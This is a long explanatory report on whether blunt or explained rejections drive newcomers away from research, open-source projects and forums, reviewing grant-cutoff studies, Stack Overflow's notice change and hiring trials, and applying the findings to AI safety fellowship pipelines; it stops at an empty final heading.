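# How blunt rejection affects whether newcomers stay, and what that means for AI safety research

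## What a rejection consists of and how its effect is measured

Research fields, software projects and online forums renew themselves by taking in newcomers, people making their first few contributions or applications. They also reject much of what newcomers offer, as when a journal declines a paper, a software project's maintainers refuse a code change, or a fellowship tells an applicant that its places are full. Some of those rejected try again, and others never come back. Editors, maintainers and selection committees have long disagreed about how candid a rejection should be. Some think plain criticism keeps standards up and treats the newcomer as an adult, while others think it scares off people who would have become good. Much of the disagreement is over the factual question of whether candid negative feedback drives newcomers away and, if so, which part of it does.

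Studies usually measure whether rejection drives newcomers away by retention, the share who contribute or apply again within a stated period. The result can depend on the length of that period and on what counts as coming back. Bapna, Benson and Funk (2021), in *Rejection Communication and Women's Job-Search Persistence*, ran an experiment with applicants whom a staffing company had turned down, and counted those who applied to that company again within two months. An applicant who found work elsewhere and did not reapply would count as lost. Liu (2025), in *Managing by Feedback*, studied code review (the checking of a programmer's changes by a colleague) on the software platform GitHub, and matched developers to their employment histories on LinkedIn. This makes it possible to distinguish a move to another firm from a move out of the industry. The distinction matters for a research field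 because, unlike a single employer, it loses only the people who leave the field altogether.

### Four parts

Suppose a programmer sends a first code change to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The maintainer replies that the project won't take the change because an existing function already does the same job, that the tests were clear and welcome, and that two open bugs of about the same size need someone to fix them. This reply contains a decision, a reason, a tone and a suggested next step. Any of these can vary while the others stay the same. For example, the maintainer could still reject the change but not mention the existing function, sneer at the programmer for missing it, or leave out the bugs.

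The common kinds of rejection differ in what they contain. An explained rejection gives the person reasons they could act on. A form rejection is the same short message sent to everyone who is turned down, with no reason specific to the person. With silence, the newcomer gets no reply and has to infer the decision.

Psychologists who study hiring make similar distinctions. Cortini, Galanti and Barattucci (2019), in *The Effect of Different Rejection Letters on Applicants' Reactions*, use an existing distinction between the fairness of an outcome, of the process that led to it, and of the personal treatment people receive along the way. An applicant can think the outcome unfair but the treatment fair, or the reverse. Ployhart, Ryan and Bennett (1999), in *Explanations for selection decisions*, gave students written scenarios that separately varied the decision, the information in the explanation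 and the sensitivity of its wording. They then asked the students how fair the process seemed and how they saw themselves and the organisation.

The reason for a rejection can never be fully separated from its tone, because a reason can carry a tone of its own. Bapna and colleagues used three text messages that differed only in the reason given. One said that the chosen candidates were closer matches for the position, another said that they were better qualified, and the third gave no reason. All three thanked the applicant, apologised, and linked to other openings. Yet in a separate survey, people often found the "better qualified" message demeaning or rude, though it contains no rude words.

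### Clear or rude

In this report, a blunt rejection is one that states the negative judgement directly, without softening it. It may be polite or rude, and it may or may not give a reason. In ordinary speech, "blunt" can also mean unpleasant, and this ambiguity confuses the dispute about candour.

Liu contrasts "This is bad code," which is negative but aimed at the work, with "What's wrong with you to write such bad code?", which is aimed at the person. Liu's classifier, a language model trained to detect hostile speech, labels only the second toxic. Liu scores each comment on whether it is toxic, positive, and constructive, meaning specific enough to act on, and a comment can be these in any combination. The line between toxic and non-toxic is not sharp, though, and an offer of help can shift the score. The classifier gives "This is bad code" a 0.918 probability of being non-toxic, which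 rises to 0.988 when the sentence goes on to suggest adding a loop. It also labels "Reject. We can learn nothing from your paper" toxic, with a probability of 0.674, though some academics would call that merely a bad referee report.

Other studies combine what Liu tries to separate. HASEL, a software engineering research group at the University of Auckland, asked developers how they would react to constructive and destructive review comments, and defined a destructive comment as one that is both nonspecific and inconsiderate. If developers say such a comment saps their motivation, it is unclear whether the vagueness or the rudeness is the cause. Of respondents who receive review comments, 55% reported getting nonspecific negative feedback at least once a year and 22% reported inconsiderate negative feedback. So at least 33% get vague criticism in a typical year without getting rude criticism,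 and we can learn little about their experience from reactions to comments that are both. Some of the developers also said they preferred direct comments, even ones that might look harsh, because they are easier to act on.

### Why the obvious comparison misleads

The natural way to measure the effect of rejection is to compare the shares of rejected and accepted newcomers who come back. An invented example shows how this can mislead. Of 100 newcomers, 50 are committed and 50 are casual. Whether accepted or rejected, 60% of the committed newcomers and 10% of the casual ones will return. Reviewers can't see commitment, but committed people tend to do better work, so reviewers accept 32 of the committed newcomers and 8 of the casual ones.

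| | Accepted | Of whom return | Turned down | Of whom return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 32 | 19.2 | 18 | 10.8 |
| Casual | 8 | 0.8 | 42 | 4.2 |
| All | 40 | 20 (50%) | 60 | 15 (25%) |

In this example, each newcomer's chance of returning to a forum is fixed before the decision to accept or reject them, so rejection has no effect. Half of the accepted newcomers return, but only a quarter of the rejected do. This gap exists only because the accepted newcomers were already more likely to return, which statisticians call a selection effect. A moderator looking at these numbers would wrongly conclude that rejection halves retention.

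If researchers could label each newcomer as committed or casual, the problem would disappear, because committed people return at 60% in both groups and casual people at 10%. Real data seldom include that label. Researchers can adjust for what they observe, such as past output, but a first contribution shows little about commitment.

The same problem affects comparisons of tone. Reviewers may be harshest about the weakest work, and the people who do that work may have been the most likely to leave anyway. Liu gives this as one reason the effects of feedback are hard to determine.

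### Designs that get round it

A good comparison needs two groups that were alike before the refusal. Researchers have a handful of ways to find or make them.

Many selectors score applicants and accept everyone above a cut-off. Applicants one point above and one point below it are probably similar, and which side they land on depends a good deal on luck. The researcher plots the later outcome against the score and looks for a jump at the cut-off. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2021) reviews this method, which dates from 1960. In the invented example, suppose the people close to the cut-off are half committed and half casual. Then 35% return on each side, so the researcher finds no jump and correctly concludes that rejection had no effect.

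The main threat to this method is that applicants may be able to control their scores precisely. If they know the pass mark and the keenest can push themselves just over it, the groups on either side are no longer alike. Researchers therefore check whether suspiciously many people sit just above the line, and whether the two groups already differed before the decision. Even when these checks find no problem, the method describes only people near the line, and a newcomer whose work fell far below the cut-off may react quite differently to rejection. It also can't separate the effect of being refused from the effect of missing out on the grant or place that people above the line received.

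**Lenient and strict judges.** When cases are assigned to decision-makers more or less at random, some newcomers get a lenient judge and others a strict one. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) uses patent examiners to explain how this helps measure a decision's effect. Startups that win a patent may file more patents later because they were better firms to begin with, but a firm's quality doesn't affect which examiner it gets.

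In a simple example, a lenient judge accepts 60% of newcomers, a strict one accepts 20%, and both see the same mix of people. Suppose that 35% of each judge's newcomers would return if rejection had no effect, but that being rejected lowers anyone's chance of returning by 10 points. The lenient judge rejects 40%, so that judge's overall return rate falls by 4 points, to 31%. The strict judge rejects 80%, so that judge's rate falls by 8 points, to 27%. Dividing the 4-point gap in return rates by the 40-point gap in acceptance rates gives 0.10, the true effect, without anyone needing to know which newcomers were committed.

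Estimation is harder with many judges because researchers have to estimate each judge's leniency from that judge's own decisions. If the estimate for a newcomer's judge includes that newcomer's case, some of the selection effect returns, so Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend leaving the case out. They also caution that the judge must affect the outcome only through the decision, which matters more for the study of rejection. They think this is a reasonable assumption for patent examiners unless the examiners did other things, such as giving the firms advice. Reviewers of code and papers do give advice, and a strict reviewer may also be curt. If so, the design measures the combined effect of strictness and curtness.

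Liu studies this concern directly. Some GitHub teams use scripts that assign reviewers at random to spread the work, so chance determines whether a developer gets a reviewer who habitually writes toxic comments. Liu again uses the leave-out idea, measuring this habit from the reviewer's comments to other developers. Toxic reviews are more likely to end in refusal of the code, so Liu looks at the code that developers write afterwards, not the code under review. This avoids a mechanical link between toxicity and the outcome, but on its own it can't separate the effect of an insult from the discouragement of being turned down. Liu's developers are formal members of professional teams, so leaving is much harder for them than for a stranger on a forum.

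**Sudden changes of rule.** When a forum replaces its curt rejection notice with a fuller one, researchers can compare people turned down shortly before the change with people turned down shortly after. Cattaneo and Titiunik count before-and-after designs as relatives of the cut-off method, with the date in place of the score. Temple University's *If at first you don't succeed, try, try again* (2025) describes work by Sunil Wattal on improved rejection messages in an online forum, which suits this approach. The weakness is that other things can change at the same time. If a popular course sends in keener newcomers that month, and the committed share rises from 50% to 60%, retention could rise from 35% to 40% even if the new message had no effect. A short window around the date helps, and so does comparison with a similar forum that kept its old notice.

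**Randomized trials.** The researcher assigns people to groups by chance, so any differences between the groups at the start are accidental. Bapna and colleagues assigned 7,837 rejected applicants in India to one of their three messages over 26 weeks, and anyone the company rejected again got the same message as before. The trial began in February 2020, and COVID lockdowns started partway through. The lockdowns affected all three groups alike, so the groups could still be compared, though a before-and-after comparison would have been unreliable.

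Few selectors would agree to reject people at random, so trials usually start with people who have already been rejected and vary the message. They give strong evidence about the effects of the reason, the tone and the next step, but they don't measure the effect of the decision itself, for which studies based on cut-offs and judges remain better evidence. Trials also differ in what they measure. Cortini and colleagues randomly varied real rejection emails by delay (two weeks or two months), by formal or informal address, and by whether they used the applicant's name, then sent a questionnaire that about half of the applicants in the analysis answered. Asking people whether they intend to apply again is easier than waiting to see whether they do, but their intentions may not match their later behavior. The scenarios that Ployhart and colleagues gave students are even less realistic, because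 the students had not lost anything.

### The case of AI safety

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, and people enter it through a series of steps often called the talent pipeline. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide, describes a typical route. A newcomer takes an introductory course of five or six days with the training organisation BlueDot, then perhaps joins a three-day online hackathon run by the research group Apart. Writing up a result as a post on the forum LessWrong gives later selectors something to judge. Next comes a part-time project under a mentor, by default through the online program SPAR, then a full-time paid fellowship, and finally a job. The later steps are more selective. The guide estimates that people who apply to several SPAR projects have about a 20%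 chance of getting in. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that MATS, a large fellowship that pairs fellows with mentors, made 126 offers to 2,203 applicants in summer 2026. The AI company Anthropic took 32 fellows from more than 2,000 applications in autumn 2025.

These programs have far more applicants than places, so they have to reject people, many of them capable, and can choose only how they do it. If the manner of rejection drives able people out, the field loses many of them, and a better letter would be an easy fix. If it doesn't, careful letters take time away from mentoring. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists rejection among the pipeline's "leaks": rejected applicants feel discouraged and stop applying. The post labels some of its leaks as speculation and gives no count for this one. Even a count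 wouldn't show how many people left because they were rejected, since some would have left anyway, like the casual newcomers in the invented example.

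## The effect of being turned down, whatever the wording

Even a kind, well-explained rejection may drive some people away simply because they were turned down. The best evidence comes from two studies that used research funders' cut-offs to compare junior researchers who narrowly won a grant with others who narrowly lost. Neither study varied the wording of the letters, so both measure the effect of refusal under whatever wording the funder used.

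### Near misses at the NIH

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research in the United States, awards R01 grants, which average $1.3 million over five years. At some universities, winning one can put a young scientist on course for tenure. Expert panels score the applications, and the NIH funds those that score better than a cutoff, which depends on its budget.

*Early Career Failures Can Make You Stronger in the Long Run* (Kellogg Insight, 2019) describes a study by Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang, who had records of all 778,219 R01 applications to the NIH from 1990 to 2005. They looked at junior scientists, who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. They compared 623 near misses, who scored just below the funding line, with 561 narrow winners, who scored just above it. Before the decision, the two groups did not differ detectably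 on anything the team measured, including past papers and citations.

After the decision, more of the near misses than the narrow winners disappeared from the NIH system. The team counted scientists as active if they applied for or received an NIH grant at some later point. A year after the decision, the near-miss group had 11.2% fewer active members than the narrow winners, and in the seventh year the gap was still 11.8%. The gap outlasted the five-year grant, so the winners' funding alone can't explain it. Using the cut-off method, the team estimated that one near miss led to a 12.6% chance, or about one in eight, of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years. These people had already spent years in training, and their proposals were about as good as the ones that won.

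Kellogg Insight treats disappearance from the NIH system as a good indication that people had given up research altogether, but the measure would also count scientists who moved abroad or got funding from a company or charity.

The near misses who stayed did better than the narrow winners who stayed. Both groups published about the same number of papers per person over the next ten years, but in the first five, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were "hits", among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The gap was similar in the next five years. The near misses also had about $290,000 less NIH money each over the first five years.

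One explanation is that refusal drove out the weaker scientists, leaving a stronger group behind. To test it, the team removed narrow winners from the data until both groups had lost the same proportion of people, choosing those who had produced the fewest hits from the most papers. This favours the winners, because real attrition would hardly pick out exactly the people who were going to do worst. The near misses still had more hits and more citations per paper. The team also found no observable difference between the stayers in the two groups before the decision. New collaborators, new institutions and changes of topic didn't explain the gap either, although near misses tended slightly to move into fashionable areas. The team concluded that the setback itself had probably made people better, perhaps by teaching them something or making them work harder.

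### Near misses in the Netherlands

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, used the same kind of cut-off in the Netherlands. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of early success to bring more success. The main Dutch research funder, NWO, gives recent PhDs an early-career grant of €250,000, the Veni, and later offers a larger mid-career grant, the Vidi. It ranks the Veni applicants and funds everyone above a strict cut-off. Bol and colleagues compared applicants in the first two places below the cut-off with those in the first two places above it.

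Of the people just above the funding line, 59% later applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 40% of those just below it. No other pair of neighbouring ranks differed significantly, as one would expect if the decision, not the quality of the applicants, caused the gap. Bol and colleagues could also check whether the missing applicants had left research, which the NIH figures leave open. They had not left academia or moved abroad in greater numbers, but were still working as researchers and had chosen not to compete.

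The near-losers also won less often when they did apply. Overall, 26% of the near-winners later won a mid-career grant, against 10% of the near-losers. That works out to a success rate among applicants of about 44% for the near-winners and 25% for the near-losers. If the near-losers had applied as often as the near-winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won. If the extra applicants had instead succeeded at the near-winners' rate, about 18% would have. So applying less often accounts for between about a third and a half of the 16-point gap, and the rest comes from the near-losers' lower success rate once they applied.

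Over the next eight years, the near-winners received about €180,000 more in grants than the near-losers, not counting the Veni itself. By 2018, 28% of the near-winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the near-losers.

Bol and colleagues attribute the drop in applications to discouragement and lack of resources, but their data can't separate the two. A Veni gives its winner time to write a good Vidi proposal, and it looks impressive on a CV. Someone without these advantages may not be discouraged at all and still decide, correctly, that the next application isn't worth the effort. However, Bol and colleagues think some near-losers underrate their chances, and suggest that funders tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came.

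Both studies found that a narrow refusal makes people less likely to come back to the same kind of competition. The Dutch effect looks larger, at 19 points compared with 12.6 for the NIH, but the NIH team counted any later application or grant over ten years, whereas Bol and colleagues counted applications to a single competition.

The studies differ on the quality of later work. Bol and colleagues found no difference at the threshold between near-losers and near-winners in publications, citations or h-index (a combined measure of the two). The results may differ partly because the Dutch figures include Veni applicants whether or not they competed again, while the NIH team's main comparison covers only scientists who stayed active.

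### Whether the setback made anyone better

An invented example shows how comparing only the people who apply again can mislead, even after a correction like the NIH team's. Take 100 near misses and 100 narrow winners, and suppose that 40 people in each group will publish very well over the next few years, whatever the funder decides. Sixty of the winners apply again, regardless of how well their papers are doing, so 24 of those 60 are publishing very well. The near misses are warier, and only 50 of them apply again: all 40 whose papers are doing very well, plus 10 others. Among those who apply again, 80% of the near misses are publishing very well, against 40% of the winners, although being turned down improved nobody's work. Removing the 10 weakest returning winners, to leave 50 in each group, raises the winners' share only to 48%.

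Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, think something like this produced the NIH result. They repeated both studies on 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Like the NIH team, they found that near misses who applied again had the higher citation impact in the years between the two applications. But when they counted everyone near the line, including those who never reapplied, the funded and unfunded did about equally well. Among those who reapplied, the unfunded also tended to have the better citation record before the first decision, so the refusal can't have caused that difference.

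The NIH team saw no such earlier difference in its own data, so the question isn't fully settled for the NIH. Elsewhere the setback effect looks fragile. It disappeared at every funder when Traag and colleagues measured it over ten years instead of five. An eLife reviewer of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* read its supplementary results as showing the effect at only one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund.

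The finding about persistence held up much better. For an applicant of average quality, Traag and colleagues estimated a 36% chance of applying to the same funder again within five years after a success, and 29% after a refusal. The statistical model behind these estimates has to infer each applicant's quality from citations and review scores, but the result survived most changes to the model's assumptions. All but one of the funders they could analyse separately showed the same pattern. Refused applicants who came back got review scores about as good as those of earlier winners, so the disadvantage came mainly from not applying.

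Their data also show how much a naive comparison exaggerates the effect of rejection. Of all funded early-career applicants, 26% won a later grant, against 15% of the unfunded. Near the cut-off, where the two groups were alike, the figures were 20% and 18%, so most of the original gap was a selection effect. But Traag and colleagues could follow people only within one funder, so a refused applicant who went to a different funder counts as someone who gave up.

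### First-time authors

Most researchers are first rejected by a journal or a conference, well before they apply for a grant. There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that follows first-time authors after a journal or a machine-learning conference turns them down, though the literature on journals is large and may contain one. The closest recent work follows papers rather than their authors.

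Much of the evidence comes from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes every submission with its scores and the decision. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, matched 77.1% of 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 to records in a large database of papers. The missing ones were mainly rejected papers that nobody had reposted to a public preprint server. ICLR accepts between 26% and 33% of submissions in a year, so the missing papers can be at most about a third of those rejected. But this doesn't tell us how many rejected researchers persisted, because many of the matched papers will have been posted as preprints before the decision, and researchers whose papers are missing may have moved on to a better idea rather than given up.

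Authors often withdraw a paper once they see its first scores. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) reports that in 2025, authors withdrew 56.2% of the papers in the lowest-scoring tenth and 0.5% of those in the highest. Only 0.3% of the lowest tenth were accepted, so withdrawing was a sensible way to save time, and many of those papers may have gone straight to another conference. The data cover submissions, so they don't show whether an author was a first-year student or a professor with nine other papers under review.

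There is some evidence that people avoid rejection before it happens. In a survey reported in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), 28.4% of machine-learning authors said they had refrained from submitting to conferences that publish rejected papers with their reviews. More than half of them mentioned worrying that reviewers elsewhere would mark the paper down if they learned another conference had rejected it. A gentler rejection letter wouldn't remove the public record that concerns these authors.

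The only study here that asked junior researchers directly is older and very small. *How Visualization PhD Students Cope with Paper Rejections* (Agarwal, Latif and Beck, 2020) analysed answers from 24 students in a branch of computer science. Nine said reviews were painful to read at first, and sixteen said they had resubmitted rejected work in a shorter form or to a lower-ranked venue. None reported abandoning a paper after repeated rejections, but eleven either skipped that question or had never had the same paper rejected twice, so that finding rests on at most 13 people. Agarwal and colleagues also recruited through the field's own mailing lists and chat channels, where people who had given up would be hard to find.

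A better study looks feasible, because ICLR's scores, decisions and authors are public and luck plays a large part in who gets into conferences of this kind. Huang cites an experiment at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees judged the same 166 submissions and disagreed on 25.9% of them. The study could take first-time authors with borderline scores and check which of them submitted anything anywhere in the following three years.

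### Code that projects turn down

Contributing to open-source software is closer to joining an online community, because nobody has to do it. Contributors propose changes to the code in pull requests, which the maintainers either merge or refuse. There is plenty of evidence here, but all of it is correlational or self-reported.

In *On the impact of pull request decisions on future contributions*, Legay, Decan and Mens (2018) calculated how often contributors to three large GitHub projects sent another pull request after an acceptance and after a refusal.

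| Project | Contributed again after acceptance | Contributed again after refusal | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ansible | 85.6% | 73.0% | 12.6 |
| rails | 83.9% | 69.2% | 14.7 |
| kubernetes | 95.5% | 88.2% | 7.3 |

The ansible gap equals the NIH estimate, but it is much weaker evidence that rejection has an effect. The figures cover all contributors, including regulars with hundreds of pull requests, whose work is accepted more often. Over contributors' first 50 pull requests to ansible, the acceptance rate rose from 54.2% to 80.0%. The gaps in the table could therefore be a selection effect.

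Legay and colleagues tried to allow for this. They estimated the link between a contributor's past acceptance rate and the chance of a new pull request, holding constant the number of earlier pull requests and the time since the first one. An acceptance rate 10 points higher was associated with roughly a 5% to 8% higher rate of new pull requests. They concluded that rejections lead to fewer contributions. That may be true, but two people with the same number of pull requests can still differ in skill, spare time and whether their employer pays them to work on the project, and each of these could affect both whether their work is accepted and whether they return.

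Steinmacher, Pinto and colleagues (2018), in *Almost There*, studied people who had never had a change accepted. Across 21 popular projects, they found 10,099 such people and 14,623 with at least one accepted change. In five of the projects, the first group was larger. About 85% of the 10,099 had tried only once.

That 85% is weaker evidence than it seems that a first refusal ends most people's involvement, because of how Steinmacher and colleagues defined the group. The 10,099 exclude people whose first change was refused but who later succeeded, since they count as contributors. That leaves people who failed and either stopped or kept failing, so many of them are bound to have tried only once.

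Many newcomers leave even when nobody refuses them. In *The First Issue Matters*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 45,865 cases, from 777 GitHub projects, in which a newcomer's first contribution resolved an issue (a reported bug or a request for a change). Only 21,845 of those newcomers (48%) contributed to the project again. Many people evidently fix the one bug that is bothering them and then have no reason to return, and many in Steinmacher's group probably also wanted only a single fix.

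Hao and colleagues can't estimate the effect of refusal, since everyone in their data succeeded. After adjusting for each newcomer's past activity on GitHub, they found that newcomers came back more often when project members had helped discuss the issue before the fix arrived. They call the effects in their study generally modest and warn that factors they didn't measure could explain some of them. Still, the result suggests that attention from project members matters separately from whether they accept a contribution.

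Steinmacher and colleagues also emailed 5,138 refused contributors to ask how they felt, and 335 (6.5%) replied. Of those who answered the question, 30.3% said that the refusal had demotivated them or prevented them from sending more pull requests. Nearly 80% of the respondents contributed to open source frequently, so most were experienced developers who were new to one project. Someone who had given up on open source after one bad experience would be less likely to answer an email about it.

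The replies are most useful for comparing groups of respondents. Of the 215 people who agreed with the decision, 37 (17%) felt demotivated, compared with 62 (59%) of the 105 who disagreed. The paper's text gives the second figure as 62.6%, but that comes from dividing by the 99 people who felt demotivated. Whether people agreed depended a good deal on the reason for the refusal. Of the 52 who said that someone else's change had already done the job, 7 disagreed, compared with 27 of the 45 who put the refusal down to a difference of opinion with the team. These figures can't prove that disagreement makes people feel demotivated, since a thin-skinned person may be prone to both. But they fit the idea that much of the harm attributed to refusal comes from refusals that seem wrong to the person refused.

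### When refusal brings people back

One well-known study points the other way. *Rising from Failure and Learning from Success* (Deichmann and van den Ende, 2014) used 12 years of records from a multinational firm's scheme for collecting radical ideas from its staff, in which 908 employees submitted 1,792 ideas. Having an idea rejected was associated with submitting another, although the researchers had expected employees with an accepted idea to be more likely to do so.

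According to Rotterdam School of Management's *Rejection motivates to come back for more* (2014), employees whose first idea was refused tended to submit another within four years, and were more likely to do so than employees whose first idea was accepted. The likelihood of another submission began to fall after 27 refusals, but that number shouldn't be given too much weight. The 908 employees submitted 1,792 ideas in total, at least one each, so no more than 34 can have submitted as many as 27, and the true number was probably far smaller.

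The people who returned after a refusal didn't improve much, either. Their later ideas tended to be refused again, while the few successful employees who came back tended to succeed again. If the goal was a steady flow of good proposals, the scheme kept the wrong people submitting ideas.

These are correlations too, and a selection effect could produce them, because someone who enjoys proposing ideas will collect many refusals and still go on proposing. But the direction of the result differs so much from that of the grant studies that it's worth asking what was different about the firm.

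The most obvious difference is that the employees had a job there. Submitting ideas was voluntary, and those who were refused kept their salary and colleagues. They went on working for the managers who had refused them, and could learn through their work what those managers wanted. A stranger whose pull request is refused has no such tie to the project. Having a job can't be the whole explanation, though, because most of the Dutch near-losers kept theirs in academia and still applied for grants less often. But they had no everyday relationship with the funder, and a grant proposal takes far more work than an entry in a suggestion scheme.

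Refusal was also normal in the firm because management could carry out only a few of the ideas. Employees therefore had little reason to take a refusal as a judgment of their ability. A young researcher would find it harder to shrug off losing a grant competition that explicitly judges the applicant's promise.

Success also affects whether people come back, which may be another part of the answer. An employee whose idea was accepted could implement it, which presumably left less time for thinking up another. A scientist who wins a grant gets money, time and a reputation, all of which make the next application easier to write and more likely to succeed. The refused employees might have responded much like the refused scientists and still come back more often than their own firm's winners. Separating the effect of refusal from that of success would take a third group, of people who submitted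 something and got no decision, and none of these studies had one.

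## Silence, form letters and explained rejections

Outside research, many companies collect ideas from the public online (crowdsourcing), and most people who submit one hear nothing back. In *Idea Rejected, Tie Formed*, Piezunka and Dahlander (2019) studied 70,159 organisations that had received ideas this way from 1,336,154 people. They reported in *In Crowdsourcing, You Have to Know How to Say “No Thanks”*, a summary for managers in INSEAD Knowledge, that 88% got no response to their first idea.

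### Suggestion boxes that never answer

Some of the remaining newcomers got an explicit refusal, with or without a reason, so Piezunka and Dahlander could compare both with silence. Newcomers who got a refusal without a reason were more likely to send a second idea than those who heard nothing, and those who got a reason were more likely still. They were most likely to submit again when the explained refusal matched the style of their idea, for example when someone who had written in full, formal sentences got the same back. Addressing the contributor by name made no difference. INSEAD Knowledge doesn't report the size of these effects, so managers can't use it to estimate how many extra ideas refusals would bring in.

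Nobody assigned the replies at random, so other differences may explain part of the apparent effect of silence. A company that has stopped reading its suggestion page answers nobody, and people may stop sending ideas because the page looks abandoned. Companies may also send rejections only for the more promising ideas, whose contributors were more likely to try again anyway. The comparison between bare and explained rejections is a little more reliable, because everyone in it heard from an organisation that was still paying attention. But managers may save their explanations for the contributors they hope to keep.

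A manager who doesn't reply to a newcomer may still care about them. Piezunka and Dahlander think some managers never thought of replying, while others believed silence was kinder. *Ghosting*, a set of experiments on people who end relationships by ignoring the other person, found that they care more about that person than the person realises. If the same is true of managers, newcomers mistake silence that was meant kindly for contempt.

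### Stack Overflow rewrites its notices

The best evidence on the effect of explaining rejections more fully comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Experienced users can close questions they think are unsuitable, and until June 2013 the site gave the asker one of five stock reasons, such as "not constructive" or "not a real question". Stack Overflow admitted in *The War of the Closes* (2013) that these reasons did little to help askers understand what had gone wrong. The closers often meant that the asker was ranting or that nobody could understand the question, and the company had chosen the labels because they were gentler. Askers found them both confusing and insulting.

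The new reasons included "unclear what you're asking", with a request to clarify the specific problem, and "too broad", with a request to narrow the question. These rejections were blunt, arguably blunter than the euphemisms they replaced. They were also form letters, since every question with the same fault got the same text, but they gave authors something to act on.

Aaltonen and Wattal (2025), in *Not Good Enough, but Try Again!*, compared newcomers whose first question the site rejected before the change with those whose first question it rejected afterward, using the date of the change as a cut-off. The design suits this case because newcomers who have never had a question closed are unlikely to know what the notices look like or to time a first question around them. Retention rose by about 21.7 percentage points after the change.

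The estimate changed little as the work developed. Aaltonen (2022), in *Not Good Enough, But Try Again!*, an earlier version with a slightly different subtitle, put it at 22.4 points. In the first version, *Rejecting and Retaining New Contributors in Open Knowledge Collaboration*, Aaltonen and Wattal (2020) tried many variations of the analysis and found that small changes in method made little difference. However, the 21.7-point estimate is not comparable with results from studies that waited two months or ten years for people to return.

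Better statistics can't settle which part of the change did the work, because Stack Overflow altered several things on the same day:

- For the first five days, a newly closed question now carried the label "on hold" instead of "closed", which had sounded final.
- If the author edited the question in that time, it went automatically to a queue where other users could reopen it. Before, authors had to flag the question themselves or appeal on a separate discussion site, and improved questions were almost never reopened.
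- Anyone who closed a question as a duplicate now had to link to a version that already had an answer.
- Each site in the company's network could write its own reasons for ruling a question off-topic.

The reason, the tone and the next step all changed together. A newcomer might have come back because the notice was clear, because it was less insulting, or because someone reopened the question and answered it. Wattal doesn't separate these explanations either, telling Temple University that being friendlier or more informative can make a difference.

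The change may also have altered who got rejected. The company dropped the reasons "too localized" and "general reference" because moderators who checked a sample found that users had misapplied them in a huge share of cases. If decent questions that would once have been wrongly closed now stayed open, the newcomers still being rejected would be a weaker group than before. If weaker newcomers are less likely to return, the true effect of the notices is larger than 21.7 points. But if the people whose questions were unfairly closed had been unusually angry and mostly left, removing them from the rejected group would raise its retention even if nobody reacted differently to the new wording. The change in who got rejected probably doesn't explain the whole 21.7-point rise, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

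### More people, but not better ones

Aaltonen and Wattal also asked whether the fuller notices taught newcomers to write better questions. They used a mediation model to try to separate two possible effects of the notices: improving what a given person does, and changing which people stay. All the effect they found came from changing who stayed. More people came back, which produced more questions, but they found no evidence that the notices led individuals to write better questions or more of them.

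As an invented example, if 30 of every 100 rejected newcomers used to return, 52 now do, and each returner asks three more questions of the same typical quality as before, the site gets 156 questions instead of 90. Wattal made the same point in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nobody likes rejection. Here's how to soften the blow* (2025), writing that the site gained content and that the change had no significant effect on quality.

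That is a good result for a site with room for any number of questions, but it would be more mixed for a fellowship with a fixed number of places. With more applicants to choose from, the fellowship might select slightly better people, but it would also have to send one more rejection for each additional applicant.

The lack of improvement is surprising because the new notices gave people much more information. The 2022 version suggested that the flat average might hide two opposite effects, such as some people learning while weaker people stayed on. The published analysis found no evidence of learning. Stack Overflow was also dissatisfied with how askers handled closed questions. When it redesigned the notices again, it promised better guidance on fixing a closed question, a way to hide the question while the asker worked on it, and easier routes to reopening (Stack Overflow, 2019).

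### "Better qualified" or "closer matches"

The Stack Overflow study can't separate the reason from everything that changed alongside it. A randomized trial can, such as the one in which Bapna and colleagues varied only the reason in text messages to an Indian staffing company's rejected applicants. These are the shares who applied to the company again within two months:

| Reason in the message | Women | Men |
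|---|---|---|
| Closer matches | 10.8% | 12.0% |
| Better qualified | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| No reason | 7.3% | 12.9% |

Men reapplied at about the same rate whichever message they got. Women were 3.7 percentage points more likely to reapply after the "closer matches" message than after the other two. If the messages made no difference, a gap that large would turn up about 2.4% of the time. The "closer matches" message brought women's reapplication rate close to men's.

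The women's result rests on few people. About 470 women got the "closer matches" message, and about 51 of them reapplied. Had they reapplied at the same rate as the other women in the trial, about 33 would have done so, roughly 18 fewer. Bapna and colleagues had predicted that women would respond well to this message, so the result is less likely to be a fluke than a pattern found afterwards. But the message didn't make women more likely to click on the link to the company's other openings. Because more than four-fifths of the applicants were men, the increase among women barely changed the overall reapplication rate, which was between 11% and 12% for each of the three messages.

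In the trial, women who were told that other candidates were "better qualified" reapplied no more often than women who got no explanation, so it doesn't support the view that any reason is better than none. They were more likely than the other women to click through to the advert for the job they had just been turned down for, perhaps to see what the successful candidates had that they lacked. Neither of the reasons given in the trial is a useful explanation, because applicants can't act on being told that someone else was a closer match.

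Bapna and colleagues suggest that the "better qualified" message puts women off by framing the rejection as a lost competition. That fits the survey in which people found that message demeaning, though they also called the message that gave no reason vague and generic. But Bapna and colleagues note in later slides that men and women judged the messages alike, so dislike of the wording can't by itself explain why only women changed their behaviour. The slides describe a larger follow-up that would ask applicants how they reacted and then track whether they reapply. The original trial was slow to reach a journal, and Aaltonen and Wattal's 2025 article still cites it as a February 2024 preprint.

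### What a reason might do

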